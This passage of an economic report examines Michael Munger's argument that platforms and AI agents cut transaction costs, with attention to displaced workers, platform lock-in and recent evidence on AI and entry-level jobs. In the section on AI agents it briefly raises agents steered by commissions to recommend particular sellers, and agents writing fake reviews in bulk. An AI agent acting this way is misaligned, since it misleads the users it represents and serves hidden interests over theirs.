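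Munger acknowledges that the Luddites had something to lose. He writes that the platform revolution "will be enormously destructive" and that economists tend to underestimate the destruction in "creative destruction". But he also says that life began to improve "before long" after the first two revolutions.

That phrase can cover decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12%. A weaver who lost his trade in 1812 could have worked for the rest of his life without seeing much of the gain.

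Munger's argument doesn't cover timing, who loses or what the new work pays, and he acknowledges this. On *Free Thoughts* he imagined talking to a former hosiery worker in a North Carolina county where manufacturing jobs had fallen from 10,000 to 1,500. The worker is 55, with a high school education and 20 years on a production line. If Munger says that things will improve because they always have, and the worker asks how, Munger can only answer that he doesn't know. He said this makes him sound like "some kind of crazy mystic". He found the advice to go to college and learn Python unsatisfactory, and admitted that his policy is little help to an unemployed person without health care.

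Studies of laid-off workers suggest that he is right to worry. Economists who followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers through the mass layoffs of the 1980s found that the workers still earned about a quarter less than expected about six years later. Most had found other work, as Munger would expect, but it paid much worse. In a review friendly to Munger, the Competitive Enterprise Institute also grants that some of the new jobs may pay less or clash with family responsibilities. It mainly reassures readers by pointing out that the labour force stayed remarkably steady as a share of the population while Americans moved from farms to factories and then to services.

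Munger calls the good outcome "saltation", a leap over the usual stages of development. His example, recounted in the Trotsky's Children review, is Parisa, a young woman in Herat, Afghanistan, who was not allowed to attend school. She took a coding class on her phone and earned a rich-country income in bitcoin from the apps she wrote. He calls the bad outcome "separation", in which people in wealthy countries fall behind, mostly through no fault of their own. Those most at risk can't program and have no car or house to rent out. The reviewer imagines a cousin of Parisa's, a seamstress ruined by cheap clothing, and expects inequality to grow within countries rather than between them. Munger is not convinced that separation is inevitable, because prices are falling too.

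When asked in 2018 whether the story of the buggy whip makers was just repeating itself, Munger said it might be different this time. By his account, when cars arrived, at least five million Americans who made saddles, ran stables or built carriages lost their jobs and moved into other work.

In a darker version of the comparison, the economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that machines might replace workers as tractors had replaced farm horses. According to the notes to The Soul of Enterprise interview, the number of horses in the United States fell from 27 million in 1915 to 5 million in 1970. Horses could still pull carts in 1970, and they probably had a comparative advantage in some task, but that work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

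Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied in 2015 that people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote, and that they often want to deal with other human beings. Ownership could protect people's incomes through dividends, and votes could do so through a basic income, but neither would give anybody a job, whereas the wish to deal with other people might. People can also learn new trades, which horses could not, although this is harder for a 55-year-old than for a school leaver.

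### Platforms and the next three crises

Another objection is that established networks might lock out newcomers. When a *Free Thoughts* host raised it, Munger agreed, said that it "could be a catastrophe" and called it probably the best objection. He thought that even a better version of Airbnb might be unable to overcome the first platform's lead, because it would start without reviews. His one hope was that somebody would invent a completely different kind of service.

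This weakens his second premise. People may be legally free to start a rival platform and still have no chance of attracting users. Workers are also vulnerable. Munger's book quotes a warning that people whose ratings fall too low may lose access to a platform, and then cannot earn the good reviews that would let them back in. Someone who earns a living from three apps could lose a third of their income this way.

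The Competitive Enterprise Institute's reviewer rejects the premise that platforms have market power. A restaurant that dislikes a delivery app's fees can hire its own driver, so the app can never charge more than that would cost. This is a fair point about restaurants, but a householder with a spare room can't hire an employee to supply the millions of travellers who trust Airbnb's reviews.

In the book's closing pages, Munger expects three crises over the next decade, the second of which concerns information ownership and competition policy. He attacks a 2020 report by congressional staff for proposing that competition law protect workers and democratic ideals as well as consumers. But he concedes that nobody has worked out what to do about platforms that control personal data and can exclude people, and he expects matters to get worse before they improve.

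The Covid-19 pandemic gave businesses a new reason to replace staff. At Nando's, a restaurant chain, Munger found that the person at the till had "been transformed into a kiosk". He expected the change to outlast the virus, because a restaurant that had paid for contactless ordering would keep it in case of another outbreak.

The third is employment. Munger wants governments to stop setting wages and hours for a kind of job he considers obsolete, and to let platforms offer short-term work. His example is California, which in 2019 passed a law presuming that many gig workers were employees. He admitted that it was "hard to know which side has this right", because drivers who remain contractors face all the problems of gig work, but making them employees could put the apps out of business. In 2020, voters exempted many ride-share drivers from the law.

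He hoped the crises would force reform and that free-market advocates would have proposals ready. In the United States, the pressure eased sooner than he expected. Unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020 and was back below 4% by early 2022, although hotels and restaurants still employed fewer people than before the pandemic.

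## Munger on AI, and what the labour market shows, 2023–2026

The software described in *Tomorrow 3.0* arranges deals between people. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can also do some of the work people used to hire one another for, such as drafting a contract or answering a complaint. Since then, Munger's discussion of AI has mainly been about who may build it and whether it could run an economy, and he has said little about generative AI and employment.

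### Permission and planning

Munger discussed AI regulation with Adam Thierer on The Answer Is Transaction Costs, the podcast Munger started in 2023. The episode, *Permissionless Innovation*, came out on 21 November that year. Thierer was at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and his book on permissionless innovation had influenced Munger's *Tomorrow 3.0*.

Munger brought up a proposal by his son Kevin, a political scientist then at Penn State. In May 2023 Kevin Munger had told a conference in Dubrovnik that chatbots should not be allowed to call themselves "I", or use "we" to mean themselves and humans, because this blurs the difference between people and machines. Michael Munger said he was not endorsing the idea, called his son a "slow downer", and asked how slowing AI down would affect innovation.

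Thierer thought the worry reasonable but preferred labels on machine-made content to a ban. He also doubted that any one country could hold the technology back. He said Meta had the largest open AI model for less than two months in 2023, before a laboratory owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates released one about two and a half times as big. Munger was suspicious of international control, the obvious remedy. It reminded him of Bertrand Russell's prediction that the world would not survive the century without a single government. Munger called his position a rebuttable presumption in favour of liberty and said he was "pretty sure" a world government would be more repressive.

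Munger's point about the transaction costs of regulation came from his first job, at the Federal Trade Commission. In his account, regulators used to tell firms what was forbidden and leave them free to do anything else, but they now act more like building inspectors. A builder has to finish the house, book an appointment and wait before learning whether the inspector will accept it.

Suppose an AI product costs $10 million to develop and would bring in $15 million, but regulators reject one product in three. The expected revenue is then $10 million, so the company has no reason to start, even though regulators would probably approve the product. This calculation leaves out any harm the rejected products would have done. Munger's preference for punishing harm afterwards is easier to defend when a court can remedy the harm.

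The episode came closest to discussing employment in one of its closing jokes, in which people want to build a wall between AI and human society, and a chatbot laughs and asks who they think will write the code. Munger also described a factory where four people each make a quarter of a shoe and undercut an artisan's price by 90%. He regards the wish to protect the artisan as romantic, but the example is about the division of labour, not AI.

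Earlier in 2023 he had written about AI and central planning in *The Socialist Generation Debate*, a column in the American Institute for Economic Research's The Daily Economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu had asked whether enough computing power could do what prices do. Munger imagines an infinitely fast computer that holds a record of every resource in the country. It has to choose whether to make a widget from ten pounds of iron or an ounce of gold. The record gives the quantities of both metals but not what people would give up by using either one. That information does not exist until people create it by buying and selling in markets. Munger concludes that neither faster computers nor AI can solve the problem.

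If he is right, an economy full of AI would still need markets but might not need many workers. A program could buy the iron and run the factory for its owner, and the choices of owners and customers would still determine prices. His argument is no reason to expect anyone to hire the people who used to do the buying.

Munger returned to AI and planning with the economist Peter Boettke in February 2025, according to the episode list of *The Answer Is Transaction Costs*. In December the founder of Tbadel, a barter platform, told him about plans for AI matching. Triangulation is hard in barter because each side must want what the other has, but software could look for chains of three or four people willing to swap.

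### When the middleman is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from its user and carries out the steps itself. It might look for a flat, negotiate the rent and check the lease. Other economists have described such agents in Coase's terms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect them to cut transaction costs dramatically. Obadia (2026), in a plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, writes that AI "is collapsing" the costs of finding people, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements. Munger has not worked out what his theory implies for these agents, so the extension that follows is this report's analysis.

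Munger's central claim, that making trades cheaper to arrange creates new trade, applies easily to AI agents. In the widget example, Coda's system left £10 of costs and added a £5 fee, so trades with a benefit of less than £15 still did not happen. An agent that did everything for £3 would make trades with a benefit between £3 and £15 worthwhile.

Triangulation should fall the furthest of Munger's three costs. An app matches standard requests, such as a ride from one address to another, while an AI agent can also read an unusual request and write to twenty people who might help. Agents could also weaken the lock-in that Munger called probably the best objection to his case. For example, an agent that looked at every site would find the flats on a new rival to Airbnb, even though the rival has few visitors.

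For that to happen, the established platforms have to give agents access. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on its site on behalf of customers. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) expect a more efficient market with more choice if consumers' assistants can deal freely with businesses' agents. They think the way those agents communicate will determine how widely the opportunities are shared. A company that owned the most popular assistant and chose which sellers it could reach would itself be a platform, bigger than the existing ones.

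AI agents change transfer less. An agent can pay a bill and fill in a customs form, but the power drill still has to be delivered across town, so the $6 delivery charge that made renting more expensive than owning would remain.

AI agents could make it easier or harder for customers to trust sellers. Agents can read every review and every clause of a contract, but they can also write fake reviews by the thousand. Customers have to trust the agent as well as the seller, and a company that earns commission from a hotel has a reason to make its agent recommend that hotel. Obadia's plan describes agents as "our faithful representatives", but somebody would have to ensure that they are faithful. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to add frictions, including congestion. If applying for a flat takes no effort, a tenant's agent may apply for 500, and every landlord will need another agent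 to sort the applications.

The harder problem for Munger's theory is that AI can do the work as well as arrange it. Uber's software arranged rides, but people still did the driving. As rides became easier to arrange, people took more of them, and more people drove for money. Munger's hope that paid work will outlast jobs relies on this effect, which AI can remove by doing the driving or the drafting itself.

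Take a shop owner who wants a logo. A designer charges $200, and finding and briefing one costs the owner $60 in time and trouble. An app that cuts the $60 to $10 brings in customers to whom a logo is worth between $210 and $260, and designers get more work. An AI system that draws an acceptable logo for $2 brings in far more customers, but none of them pays a designer. Both changes make logos cheaper and only one creates work for people. (The figures are invented.)

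AI makes the outcome of Coase's make-or-buy rule harder to predict, too. Munger expects firms to shrink because software makes it cheap to buy help from outside, but AI also makes it cheap to do the work in-house. Furman (2026), who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives an example in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He believes about ten people with AI could do most of what his staff of 35 did there. The other 25 would not become freelancers selling memos to the council, because the remaining ten would not need to buy any.

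This is Furman's own judgement, not an experimental result, and he reports that friends and former colleagues mostly disliked it. He thinks AI could mostly reproduce the council's past work, but he treats deciding what the council should do in future as a separate matter. A government might keep the junior posts because its future senior economists learn the trade in them.

### Who has lost work so far

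The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment concerns young workers and comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They used monthly records for millions of Americans from ADP, a payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared the most and least exposed occupations within each age group, before and after generative AI spread. By comparing workers within the same firm, they controlled for bad years that affected the whole firm.

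In their November 2025 version, they found a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, but no similar fall for experienced workers in the same occupations. HSJ Chronicle's *It's time to address the looming crisis in entry-level work* (2026) repeats the 16% figure.

The 16% decline is relative to employment of young people in the least exposed occupations. If their employment had grown by 10%, the exposed group would have shrunk by about 8%. The figure also does not mean that 16% of the exposed group were dismissed, since many of the missing workers may never have been hired. Payroll records cannot show what became of them.

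Critics point instead to technology firms' overhiring during the pandemic and to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The comparison within firms accounts for anything that affected all of a company's staff equally, but it accounts less well for a shock that fell mostly on junior programmers, whom firms lose little by not hiring.

Brynjolfsson's team updated the study in August 2026. He told the Washington Post, "There is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*. He still thought AI would probably affect entry-level jobs, and he predicted strong demand for experienced people such as senior programmers even as AI took over more routine coding.

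The losers Munger described in 2018 were different. His hard case was a 55-year-old hosiery worker with a high school education, whom he could not honestly tell to learn Python. The Stanford figures suggest that learning Python now offers young workers less protection too. They also make his best success story, Parisa's coding career in Herat, look dated, since a customer who wants a simple app can now ask an AI system for it.

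There is much less evidence of an effect across the whole economy. In the interview *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, the economist Jed Kolko of the Peterson Institute discusses studies that compare AI-affected jobs, places or people with others and mostly find no meaningful difference (Kolko, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Peter McCrory, the head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, also saw no significant effect on the American labour market. His assessment contrasts with a 2025 warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

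Both findings can be true, because the group in the Stanford study is small. If 2.5 million Americans aged 22 to 25 work in the most exposed occupations, a 16% loss would be 400,000 jobs. That would be a disaster for people leaving college, but it is only about 0.25% of total American employment, and ordinary monthly revisions to the statistics could hide it.

None of this settles Munger's forecast, partly because he never gave it a date. He also predicted that a patchwork of paid tasks would replace permanent jobs, which the employment total cannot measure. The number of people who work for themselves is a better test. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, independent contractors made up 6.9% of employed Americans in May 2017 and 7.4% in July 2023. Those figures leave out people who drive for Uber in the evenings after a regular job, and they stop before AI agents became common. But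 they cover the years when Munger expected apps to start breaking up permanent jobs, and the share of contractors rose by half a percentage point.

### Two conclusions from Coase

Jobs may have held up partly because AI does individual tasks, while employers hire people for whole jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* describes AI as ready to take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. In 2026 the economist Luis Garicano and co-authors used Coase to explain when this difference protects workers. A job is a bundle of tasks, and separating them takes coordination. Workers are threatened when that coordination becomes cheap enough for employers to give some of the tasks to AI.

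For example, suppose an office worker earns $30 an hour and spends ten hours of a 40-hour week on routine letters, which cost the employer $300. An AI system could write them for $20. If explaining each case to the system and checking its answers costs another $350, the employer is better off having the worker write the letters, however well the system writes. Once better software cuts the $350 to $50, the employer saves $230 a week by using the system. An office with four such workers can then manage with three, because the system takes over 40 hours of their weekly work. These figures are also invented, but they show how people could suddenly lose their jobs to an AI system that had been able to do the task for years.

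Automation's effect on pay depends on which task it takes over. Uber's app took over navigation and left drivers with only the driving, which many more people can do. If the app had taken over the driving instead, the drivers who knew the city best would have been worth more.

Munger starts from the same fall in coordination costs but is more hopeful. He thinks it frees workers from depending on one employer, because a person with a specialised skill can sell it to many. His model is the film crew, whose members arrive knowing how their tasks fit together. By Garicano's reasoning, this also makes them easier to replace with AI. A producer who already buys lighting, subtitles and sound editing separately, each to a known standard, can use AI for any one of them without disrupting the rest. A permanent employee with an untidy mix of duties is harder to replace, because nobody has written down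 where one duty ends and the next begins.

Munger's independent worker does better when selling a finished product. The person who makes pickles in a flat could use an AI system to handle the website, tax return and customer messages, and keep the time saved, at least until other pickle makers did the same and the price of pickles fell.
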